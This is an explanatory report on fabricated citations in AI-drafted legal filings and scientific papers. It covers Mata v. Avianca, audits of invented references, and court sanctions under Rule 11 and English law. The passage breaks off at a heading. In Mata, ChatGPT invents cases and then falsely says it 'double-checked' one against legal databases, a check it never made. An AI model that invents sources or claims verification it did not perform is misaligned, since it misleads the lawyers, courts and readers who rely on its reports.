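# Accountability for fabricated claims in documents drafted with language models

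## How an invented fact reaches a signed document

Lawyers, scientists and grant applicants use language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT that write text in response to requests, to draft documents. The drafts sometimes contain court decisions, quotations, references or data that do not exist. An invented item that a document presents as real is a fabricated claim, regardless of intent. A lawyer who copies an invented case in good faith has still filed a fabricated claim. Several people have usually worked on the document by the time it reaches a court, journal or funder, which then has to decide which of them should be held accountable for the fabrication.

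### What a model does with a request for a source

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text isn't labeled true or false, so the model learns what fluent writing looks like without learning which statements are correct. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but the title of a particular dissertation follows no pattern. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, it produced three different titles, all wrong. Such plausible but false output is called hallucination, and tests that score a lucky guess above "I don't know" help it persist.

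A request for a supporting court case works the same way. An American case citation has a fixed format: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model can fill in that format piece by piece, with each piece likely given the ones before it. If the training text mentioned a case often, the likeliest pieces tend to form the real citation. If the text mentioned it rarely, or no such case exists, the model still produces something in the right format. It doesn't look anything up unless the product also searches a database. Searching helps but doesn't eliminate hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents.

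A fabricated citation is hard to spot because many of its parts are real. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) documents author lists assembled from real-sounding surnames in the right field, and well-known journals and conferences attached to titles they never published. Each part looks correct by itself. In a 2023 experiment summarized in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder found real author names joined to fictitious titles. A reader who recognizes the names may therefore trust the reference more than a novice would.

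Newer models invent references less often, but they still do it. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took one reference out of each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. In 55.4% of the responses, the title matched no paper in any of four indexes; the rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. One model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. The models declined to answer in only 1.7% of cases. The prompts demanded complete bibliographic details, so rates in everyday use may differ.

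### Mata v. Avianca

The standard example of an invented fact reaching a signed document is *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the federal trial court in Manhattan. It was the first such case to draw wide attention, and other courts had cited it 289 times by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's count from the legal database Lexis. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which held 1,455 decisions by May 17, 2026, includes an earlier decision in which an Australian appeal court rejected fictitious authorities six weeks before *Mata*.

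Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight to New York in August 2019. In January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss his suit, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Steven Schwartz, who researched the reply, had practiced only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and thought it was a kind of super search engine.

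Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* quotes Schwartz's requests to ChatGPT. The first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing. ChatGPT responded with general statements to that effect but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases. These later requests all presupposed that such cases existed, and ChatGPT responded with invented ones.

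The most important invented case was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, leads to a page of the Federal Reporter where a different decision appears, and its docket number also belongs to another case. Two of the three judges on the supposed panel sit on the Eleventh Circuit, and the third sits on the Fifth.

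Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), filed on March 1, quotes Varghese at length and ends with his declaration under penalty of perjury that the contents are true. He had checked it for flow and grammar but had read none of the cases. Schwartz had seen only the excerpts ChatGPT generated. He later testified that he had looked for the full text of Varghese and couldn't find it, but it was unclear from his answer whether he looked before this filing or only before the next one.

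Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases, and named seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz said he assumed ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere hard to access. Neither man ever withdrew the filing.

In April, after its own search, the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got extra time by falsely writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 he swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching purported copies or excerpts of eight of the decisions. Simon Willison noticed, in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, that the first five attachments were scanned screenshots that still showed a button from the ChatGPT page. The supposed Varghese opinion opens with a claim over a man's death, turns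 into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion.

At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and the reply was yes, according to the exchange printed by the technology site Hackaday (2023). When he asked for the source, the reply was an apology for the confusion and a statement that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on the databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. No check had taken place, and Willison points out that the program had no means of making one. He attributes the wording to how often people answer "are you sure?" that way.

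It matters when Schwartz asked ChatGPT about the cases, and his accounts conflict. In his May 25 affidavit, the first admission from his side that the cases were fake, he suggested that ChatGPT had reassured him before one of the filings. In his June 6 declaration, he placed the exchange after May 4, when the court ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be penalized, and said the reply confirmed a suspicion he already had. Castel treated the change in his account as evidence of bad faith.

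On June 22, 2023, Judge Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named on an invented opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He added that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief in March or the court's orders in April. In a separate opinion, he dismissed Mata's claim because the time limit had expired, CBS News reported.

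### The people along the way

OpenAI, which trained the model, was at the start of the chain. It warned at the foot of the ChatGPT page that the model might give inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Willison doubts that users read such warnings, and Schwartz's conduct supports his view. A model that more often gave no answer would have been a better safeguard. This was possible in 2023. When Willison asked ChatGPT that May for a summary of Varghese, it sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes replied that it could find no information about the case.

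The next party is often a vendor, which builds a product such as a legal research tool on a developer's model. Mata involved no vendor, because Schwartz used ChatGPT directly. A vendor's tool could have linked every citation to the text of the decision, and a citation with no text to link to would have stood out.

Schwartz, who drafted the document, knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision, so he could have checked the cases in minutes. Failing to find a case in the Federal Reporter was reason enough to drop it. LoDuca, who signed the document, could have looked up even one of the cases before March 1 or asked Schwartz how he had found them. Castel remarked that even in late April, reading the opening passages of Varghese would have shown LoDuca that it made no sense.

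The lawyers' firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, could have bought fuller access to federal decisions before one of them needed it, and could have told its staff that chatbots can make things up. It expanded its subscription and arranged training on artificial intelligence only after the affair had become public.

The gatekeeper is whoever decides whether the document takes effect. Here it was the court, but it can also be a journal or a funder. This court did its job, with help from an opponent who had every reason to look up the citations. A scientific paper has no such opponent. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two of the citations still contained placeholder text that the model hadn't filled in, and one of those two credited a paper to "Firstname Lastname". Authors and reviewers had let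 both through.

The person harmed comes last. Mata could have done very little to prevent this, since he had hired lawyers to do the research. The invented cases probably did not hurt him, because his claim was out of time. Castel wrote that the deception also harms the opponent who pays to expose it, the judges whose names appear on bogus opinions, and the court, which loses time for other cases.

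### When others rely on the document

The same invented case would have done no damage in Schwartz's private notes. A document is high-stakes when other people rely on it without rechecking it and it affects money, rights or medical treatment. Mata's filing asked a court to let a claim for damages proceed. If nobody had looked up the citations, the court might have based a ruling on them. That has since happened in another case. In *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*, Willison relays a report by the legal journalist Joe Patrice that a trial judge issued an order based on fake cases and an appeals court then stopped the order.

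This kind of reliance can spread a fabrication well beyond the document where it first appeared. Castel attached the text of Varghese to his opinion as a warning, with a watermark to show that it should not be cited. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially included the full text and added links from its citations to other fake cases. The companies removed the text within a few days. In medicine, clinicians are the readers at risk. In an earlier audit of published papers, Topaz and colleagues found one on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Few surgeons would look up all 30 before taking guidance from the paper.

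### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

At the hearing in June 2023, the two lawyers blamed ChatGPT for tricking them (Fortune, 2023). Their complaint confuses ideas that should be kept separate.

A cause is anything that helped bring about the outcome. Schwartz's request for more cases, the way OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, and the firm's limited research subscription were all causes of the invented cases. A cause need not be a person or involve wrongdoing.

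Blame is a judgment that someone fell short, given what that person knew and could have done, so Castel assessed the two lawyers separately. He faulted Schwartz for avoiding the truth after failed searches had pointed to it, and LoDuca for signing without making any inquiry.

Accountability means having to explain an error, correct it and bear the consequences. On May 4, the court ordered only LoDuca to answer for the filing, although he had not written it. He was Mata's only lawyer of record, and the court did not yet know about Schwartz's part.

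The Levidow firm and its two lawyers owed the $5,000 "jointly and severally", which means the court could collect the whole sum from any of them. Castel did not have to find that the firm had acted in bad faith, because the federal rule on court filings holds a firm responsible for its lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances. The money went to the court. Avianca's lawyers had not asked for their costs, and Mata received a letter but no money.

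## What counts as a fabricated claim, and how often it occurs

Varghese was easy to classify as a fabrication because no court had ever decided it. Many fabricated claims are only partly invented. A reference may give a real paper's title but list the wrong authors, or a brief may quote words that a real judge never wrote. The number of fabrications a study finds depends a good deal on which of these the researchers count.

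### Kinds of fabricated claim

The plainest kind of fabricated claim is a citation to a source that does not exist. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched papers on computing education for invented references. One such reference cites a 2025 conference paper titled "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education", which the researchers could not find in the conference's proceedings or anywhere else online. Invented sources also appear in court. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister built an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

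A reference can also cite a real source with false details. Denny and colleagues found a reference to a real paper about training for schoolteachers. The title and conference were right, but all the listed authors were wrong, and no paper in the proceedings starts on the page given.

An invented quotation puts words in quotation marks that the source does not contain. It is easy to confuse with citing a real source for a claim it does not support. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a brief that had both problems. The lawyer learned that the cases he cited were real but the quotations were not. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks, but the brief still misstated what the cases said. Lawyers and scientists often stretch a source a little, so a reasonable threshold for calling a claim fabricated is that no fair reading of the source supports it.

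Some statements are hard to classify. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it to write the most tear-jerking victim statement it could. The statement drew on what she had said, but any words presented as hers that she never used are closest to an invented quotation.

Invented data are numbers, results or records that no observation produced, such as the results of a 40-patient pilot study that a grant application reports but nobody ran. Something similar appears in court filings. Charlotin's database labels some material as fabricated "exhibits or submissions", separately from fabricated case law, and applies the label to a lawyer's filing in a Maryland case, Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand. One document can contain several kinds of fabricated claim. For a brief in Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security,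 an Arizona case, the database lists three invented decisions, five false quotations and six misrepresented decisions.

### Errors, outdated law and forgery

A typing error is not a fabricated claim, because a reader can still find the source and nothing in the reference is made up. But the two can look alike. Denny and colleagues checked 828 references by hand whose titles matched real papers but whose listed authors looked wrong. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the mistake was in the publisher's database. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 22 were typos or similar slips.

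In 225 references, the author list had a real error, usually a missing name. One reference to a brain-imaging study of programmers named only four of its six authors. Denny and colleagues did not count such omissions as hallucinations if the rest of the reference was correct, but *CiteAudit* (2026), which presents a set of test cases for citation-checking software, lists the deletion of an author as a type of hallucination. Denny and colleagues' rule seems better for deciding who should answer for a fabrication, since people have always been able to leave out a name without a machine.

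A lawyer who relies on a decision that a later court overturned has cited a real source, and it may well say what the lawyer claims. Charlotin's database labels these citations separately, as "outdated advice". In Riverchase v. Goldwyn, a Kansas appeal, the database records one overturned decision and three invented ones.

Deliberate forgery differs from other fabrication only in what the writer knew, so evidence of intent has to come from something other than the invented reference itself. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. This pattern is consistent with a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts, but does not prove that one was involved.

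The text also does not show whether a machine was involved in a fabricated claim, and the claim counts as fabricated either way. In State v. Smith, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them and denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). The court struck the citations and referred her to its disciplinary counsel without determining where they came from.

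### Real authors, invented title

The definitions are hardest to apply when a reference is partly true. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* describes a NeurIPS paper that cited nine researchers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, publisher, volume, issue and pages. It classes this as partial corruption. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) sorts fabricated references into levels, and this one would fit two of them, since one level covers titles that do not exist and another covers blends of true and false details. Topaz and colleagues, whose audit of biomedical papers appeared in The Lancet, consider only the title and count a reference as fabricated if that title belongs to no existing publication.

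A workable way to test whether a cited source exists is to see if a reader could identify one particular work from the reference. The names of nine co-authors who published together only once might be enough, in which case the source exists and the citation is badly corrupted. If a reference attaches a real, famous author's name to an unknown title, a reader can't identify any work from it, so the source does not exist.

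The reverse case, a real title with invented authors, is common. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 hallucinated references, of which 13 were entirely invented and 17 combined a real title with false details. All 17 included false authorship, and only seven named even one correct author. One credited a paper on AI code generation to three prominent scholars who had not written it. In such cases the cited paper exists and may well support the claim. The error harms the real authors, who get no credit, and the scholars named in their place, who probably don't know about it.

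### Telling an invented reference from an untidy one

Fabrications are easiest to count in scientific papers, because software can look up millions of cited titles. But a title it cannot find may be real but misspelled, garbled in extraction from a PDF, or missing from the databases.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) looked for fabricated references in all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, leading conferences on how computers process human language. They extracted about 740,000 references, kept those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, a server for papers that journals have not yet reviewed, and compared their titles with those in several databases. Their similarity score was 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. At their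 threshold of 0.9, a 60-character title could differ in six characters and still pass.

This left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers. The three researchers checked them by hand, moving on to the next paper once they had found one hallucinated reference. They called a reference hallucinated if they could find no such paper, or if they found a similar paper but at least two key details, such as the authors and the page numbers, matched no reliable source. Only 295 of the 2,950 papers (10%) contained a hallucinated reference, and the rest were false alarms.

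Many references carry a DOI or a PubMed number, a code that leads to a publication's record. Topaz and colleagues used software to fetch the record behind each code and compare it with the reference. After filtering out likely false alarms, the software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of these databases had its title. If any database had the title, they recorded a reference error, meaning a real paper with the wrong code attached.

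CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it labeled fabricated was probably not fabricated. The team tested the system on 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that considerable detail about the methods was still missing (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

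In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references were fabricated without judging each one individually. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and matched 95.1% of them in two large databases. They then removed websites and other non-academic items and extracted the titles again more carefully, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search cut it further. Some references had always remained unmatched because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases. That share held fairly steady until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the researchers treated it as a baseline and counted only the excess. For example, if 1% of references were untraceable before and 1.4% are now, they would attribute 0.4% to language models.

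Untidy references cancel out under this method, as long as people format them no worse than before. Anything else that has made references harder to trace since 2022 would inflate the estimate. But the researchers have evidence that AI is the main cause. The excess was larger in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of those signs.

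Software alone would be a poor substitute for these safeguards. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker, which Sakai's group built, flagged fewer sound references (20) but missed 15 of the faulty ones. Hardly any references in an ordinary paper are invented, so nearly all those flagged by such tools would be genuine.

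### How many there are

Topaz and colleagues examined 2,471,758 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 18, 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Of the affected papers, 2,564 had only one or two. Review articles, which doctors often read in place of the original studies, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types of paper.

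Zhao and colleagues arrive at far larger numbers. They estimate that by August 2025, hallucinated references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv and 0.21% on bioRxiv, a similar server for biology. The figure was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Their data ended that month, so they estimated the 2025 total of 146,932 hallucinated references by assuming that the trends continued to December.

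The two studies overlap in PubMed Central, where their results are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references there for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in over three years. Missing or broken identifiers probably explain much of the gap. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), Topaz and colleagues started with 125.6 million references but could verify only the 97.1 million that had a usable identifier. An invented reference may well have no identifier, or one that leads nowhere. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report pointed to a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", whose DOIs did not work. The audit did not cover that journal, but it would have missed references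 like these in any journal.

Topaz and colleagues also measured how often their software was right when it flagged a reference, but not how many fabricated references it missed. Their count of 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum, though each reference in it can be checked individually. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably a better guide to the scale of the problem, but it rests on a one-in-ten sample of PubMed Central's papers and doesn't identify individual cases.

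Even the larger estimate may be too low. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and invented references have begun to pass that test. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 ACL paper about attacks on language models, which more than one paper had cited. An author who copied that entry would have submitted a fabricated reference without using a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their check cannot be used on references without titles, which are common in physics and some other fields.

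The smaller studies, in which people checked every suspected fabrication, show the same steep rise. At the three language-processing conferences, affected papers rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of them, 3.7% of papers were affected. Denny and colleagues found three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the main American conference on computing education, and 17 in the next year's. These fields adopted language models early, so their rates probably don't apply to fields such as history.

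No study could show that a model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills and changes in which journals PubMed indexes as other possible reasons for part of the increase. But the timing fits well with language models being a cause. Papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those written with ChatGPT's help would have started appearing in large numbers in 2024, and the sharpest rise began in the middle of that year.

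Fabricated references are also spread thinly across papers. Zhao and colleagues found little growth in the number of papers whose references were mostly untraceable, and much more growth in the number with up to a tenth untraceable. Affected papers tended to come from newcomers. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62% less before 2023 than those on comparable papers. People who know a field's literature less well have a harder time noticing a false reference.

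### Real sources that do not support the claim

All of these studies of scientific papers test whether a cited source exists. Their checks would not detect a real paper cited for a finding it does not contain, an invented quotation from a real paper, or a table of made-up measurements.

To catch a misdescribed source, a person or program has to identify the exact claim, read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. Support is often a matter of degree, and no database lists which claims a source supports. Zhao and colleagues say misdescribed sources are more prevalent than invented titles and harder to detect, but they give no figure. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made a similar point when he told Retraction Watch that the references in the Lancet audit were the "tip of the iceberg". He also objected that the audit did not separate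 references that function as data in a paper from incidental ones, a distinction that matters under misconduct rules.

People misdescribed sources long before they had language models. Denny and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of computing education research, which found that authors sometimes misreported the conclusions of papers they cited. A count of misdescribed sources would therefore need a baseline from before ChatGPT, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' count of untraceable titles, but nobody has one on that scale.

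### What court decisions can count

Charlotin's database can list false quotations and misrepresented cases as well as invented ones because judges sometimes compare the cited source with the claim. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reported a total of 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 as of November 23.

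New cases seem to be slowing down. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models, but part of it may disappear as older decisions are found. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions in the database from earlier years, about 230 more than it held at the end of 2025. If Charlotin found that many old decisions late, more will probably turn up for the recent quarters too.

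The database also cannot give a rate of fabrication, because nobody knows how many filings contain fabrications that went unnoticed. It includes a fabricated citation only if an opponent or a judge noticed it, the court discussed it in more than a passing remark, and Charlotin found the decision through a tip or a search. A lawyer who quietly withdraws a bad brief may leave no decision to find. The American share is large partly because American court records are easier to access. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They may invent more cases, or courts may catch them more easily.

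Charlotin includes a case only if the court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions for cases where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Other trackers use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by counting suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in published judgments from England and Wales for 2026 alone, including cases of undisclosed AI use. A commercial list of 48 documented AI incidents included State v. Smith, although the Nebraska court had not established that AI was involved.

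A later check sometimes finds fabrications that a court did not identify. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, a federal court in Kansas warned a man who was representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through a citation checker he had built, which identified at least two hallucinations and several misrepresented sources.

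## What a signature promises to a court, and how courts grade the fault

A judge who finds an invented case in a filing often can't tell how it got there, but can see who signed the filing. In American federal courts, a person who signs a document makes a promise about its contents. Courts decide whether the signer broke that promise mainly by looking at what they did to check the document. The penalty depends much more on what the signer knew and what they did once somebody noticed the invented case.

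### The promise under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs most papers filed in federal civil cases. A lawyer, or a party without one, who presents such a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it.

So the promise is largely about effort. A lawyer who carefully looked up every case has kept it even if they were wrong about one, while a lawyer who looked up nothing has broken it, however firmly they believed the cases were real. The test is objective, as Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama explained in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). The judge looks at the signer's conduct at the time of filing and does not have to find dishonesty. Appeals courts require more when a judge raises the matter without a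 request from the opponent. In Manasco's region, the conduct must then be "akin to contempt", though she does not take that to require dishonesty either.

A brief with no fabricated claims can still break the promise, because an argument that cites only real cases may lack a basis in existing law. Rodriguez (2026), in an article on how well Rule 11 regulates lawyers' use of AI, lists citations to overruled decisions among the hallmarks that judges have learned to recognize.

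Courts treat ordinary slips differently from fabrications. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in one side's appeal briefs, but did not count typing errors or sloppy references. Judges also make small mistakes that nobody would call a failure of reasonable inquiry. Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, the leading English judgment on invented citations, reports the penalty in *Mata* as $5,000 for each lawyer and for the firm, when the three owed a single $5,000 between them.

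### When a court has to find bad faith

*Johnson v. Dunn* exposed a gap in Rule 11. In May 2025, lawyers at the large firm Butler Snow filed two motions for a former head of Alabama's prison system, whom a prisoner, Frankie Johnson, was suing. One sought permission to question Johnson under oath, and the other sought documents and answers from him. The motions contained five bad citations, which a partner, Matthew Reeves, had taken from ChatGPT. Both were discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 has excluded such motions since 1993. The committee behind the exclusion expected two other rules to cover misconduct in discovery, but Judge Manasco found that neither gave her a way to deal with a false statement of law. She called the gap an apparent accident.

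She could rely only on the court's inherent power, which is its authority to control its own proceedings and discipline the lawyers in them without a written rule. Judges can use this power to disqualify a lawyer or even dismiss a case, but they generally have to find bad faith or something equivalent, and in Manasco's region simple recklessness is not enough.

Manasco found that Reeves had gone well beyond that. Courts had warned repeatedly about invented citations. His own firm had emailed all its lawyers in June 2023 to say that a model's output could look perfectly researched and be wholly wrong, and the firm required full checks of anything a model produced. Reeves admitted that he knew of the firm's limits on AI and ignored them. She called this "recklessness in the extreme" and treated it as tantamount to bad faith. If he had put the same five citations in a motion to dismiss, for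 example, she could have relied on Rule 11 instead.

Appeals courts have a similar problem. Under the federal appeal rules, judges can make the losing side pay costs and legal fees for a frivolous appeal, even if the lawyers were merely careless, but they can't impose a fine. Whiting, which grew out of a dispute over a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, was heard by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The court could fine the two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, only by using its inherent power. Its test for bad faith has three parts: the case lacked merit at least in part, the lawyers knew or should have known it, and they had an improper motive.

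Judge John Bush, who wrote the opinion, inferred bad faith because the lawyers had used invented law to seek a result they could not get under real law, and had refused to explain themselves when the court asked. The refusal is much better evidence of bad faith than the use of invented law, which is true of nearly anyone who files an invented case, including people who believed the case was real.

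### Competence and candor

In addition to following court rules, lawyers owe professional duties that state licensing authorities enforce. Most states base these duties on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). The duty of competence includes keeping up with relevant technology, and a lawyer can breach it unintentionally. The duty of candor is narrower. It forbids *knowingly* making a false statement of law to a court, and a lawyer fooled by ChatGPT doesn't know that the statement is false.

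Judges disagree about whether that matters. Manasco declined to extend Alabama's version of the candor rule to unverified citations without guidance from the state's supreme court. In Heimkes, another case under Alabama's rules, a court found bad faith and relied on the professional rules as well as Rule 11 and its inherent power, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Manasco's reading fits the rule's wording better. The candor rule would still apply in many situations under that reading, because the model version requires lawyers to correct false statements of law they have already made. A lawyer who leaves a case in the brief after an opponent has written to say it does not exist can hardly claim not to know.

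### Referral and contempt in England

English judges start from the lawyer's duties to the court rather than from a certificate. Barristers and solicitors must not mislead a court, must work competently and may make only arguments that are properly arguable. In Ayinde, decided in June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp and a second High Court judge applied those duties to two cases.

In one case, the trainee barrister Sarah Forey signed a claim against a London council over temporary housing for Frederick Ayinde. The claim cited five cases that do not exist, and the reference for one of them belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, Forey drafted a reply that called the problems "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. Forey, who denied using AI, told the first judge that she had taken one of the cases from her own list of authorities,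 and by his account she also said she kept copies in a box. He rejected the explanation and ordered her to pay £2,000 toward the council's wasted costs.

A wasted costs order is the nearest English equivalent to a Rule 11 penalty, because a lawyer can face one for negligence. But the order compensates the opponent, so the court must also find that the lawyer's conduct caused unnecessary expense. Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison, but the person must have known that the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true.

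In Sharp's view, Forey had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and then lied about it in a signed statement. Both would be contempt. Forey had also hinted that she might have used an AI-generated summary at the top of a search page without realizing what it was, which would have made the citations themselves negligent. Sharp set that possibility aside because nobody had produced evidence for it.

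The court found that the threshold for contempt proceedings was met but chose not to start them. Forey was very junior, there were open questions about those who had trained and supervised her, and her regulator was going to investigate anyway. Sharp warned other lawyers not to treat this leniency as a precedent.

The second case was an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. The solicitor, Abid Hussain, had copied his client's AI-assisted legal research into a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and one invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Sharp took that as a sign that Hussain had been fooled, since a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail. He had honestly believed the cases were real, so he could not be in contempt, but the court reported him to his regulator.

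Referral is the usual outcome in England. Sharp wrote that public criticism alone will rarely be enough. In the worst cases the court can call in the police, because deliberately placing false material before a court to interfere with justice is a crime punishable by up to life in prison. Years before ChatGPT existed, one barrister went to prison for arranging for a fake authority to reach a court.

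English and American courts grade fault in much the same way. Carelessness is enough for the lighter penalties, and the heavier ones depend on the lawyer's state of mind. English judges refer most of these lawyers to a regulator, whereas American judges began by fining them and have only gradually come to treat referral, which Manasco called "a bare minimum", as standard.

### The argument against the signer

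In most of these decisions, courts reason that the signer vouches for the authorities in the document and cannot hand that duty to a tool. Since checking takes little effort, they conclude that a signer who does not check is at fault.

That is hard to dispute for Reeves, an experienced partner who used a consumer chatbot despite having access to excellent databases. It is less obvious for a lawyer misled by a specialist research product, or for someone without a lawyer.

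The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved a specialist AI product, Westlaw's CoCounsel. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case and was appealing his sentence, which the trial judge had increased because of his leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined. Howe had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. He then spent six hours working on the draft, and did the same for a second brief.

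The judges became suspicious because the first brief arrived as a file named "CoCounsel Skill Results". All the authorities it cited were real, but three quotations appeared nowhere in the sources, and the brief misdescribed two earlier decisions. According to Howe's brief, the court in one of them had reversed a sentence increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld the increase.

#### The signer vouches for the authorities

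Howe never denied this. He accepted full responsibility as soon as the court asked.

People without lawyers make the same promise in American federal courts, but many of them don't understand it. Sharp describes a 2023 English tax appeal in which a Mrs Harber relied on nine invented decisions that she said a friend in a solicitor's office had given her. When the tribunal asked if an AI had generated them, she said it was possible but could not see why it mattered, since she thought there must be other cases that went the same way. She saw the citations as illustrations of a point she was sure of, and had no idea that she was vouching for them. That is a good reason to blame her less, but a court should still give the citations no weight.

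#### The duty cannot go to a tool

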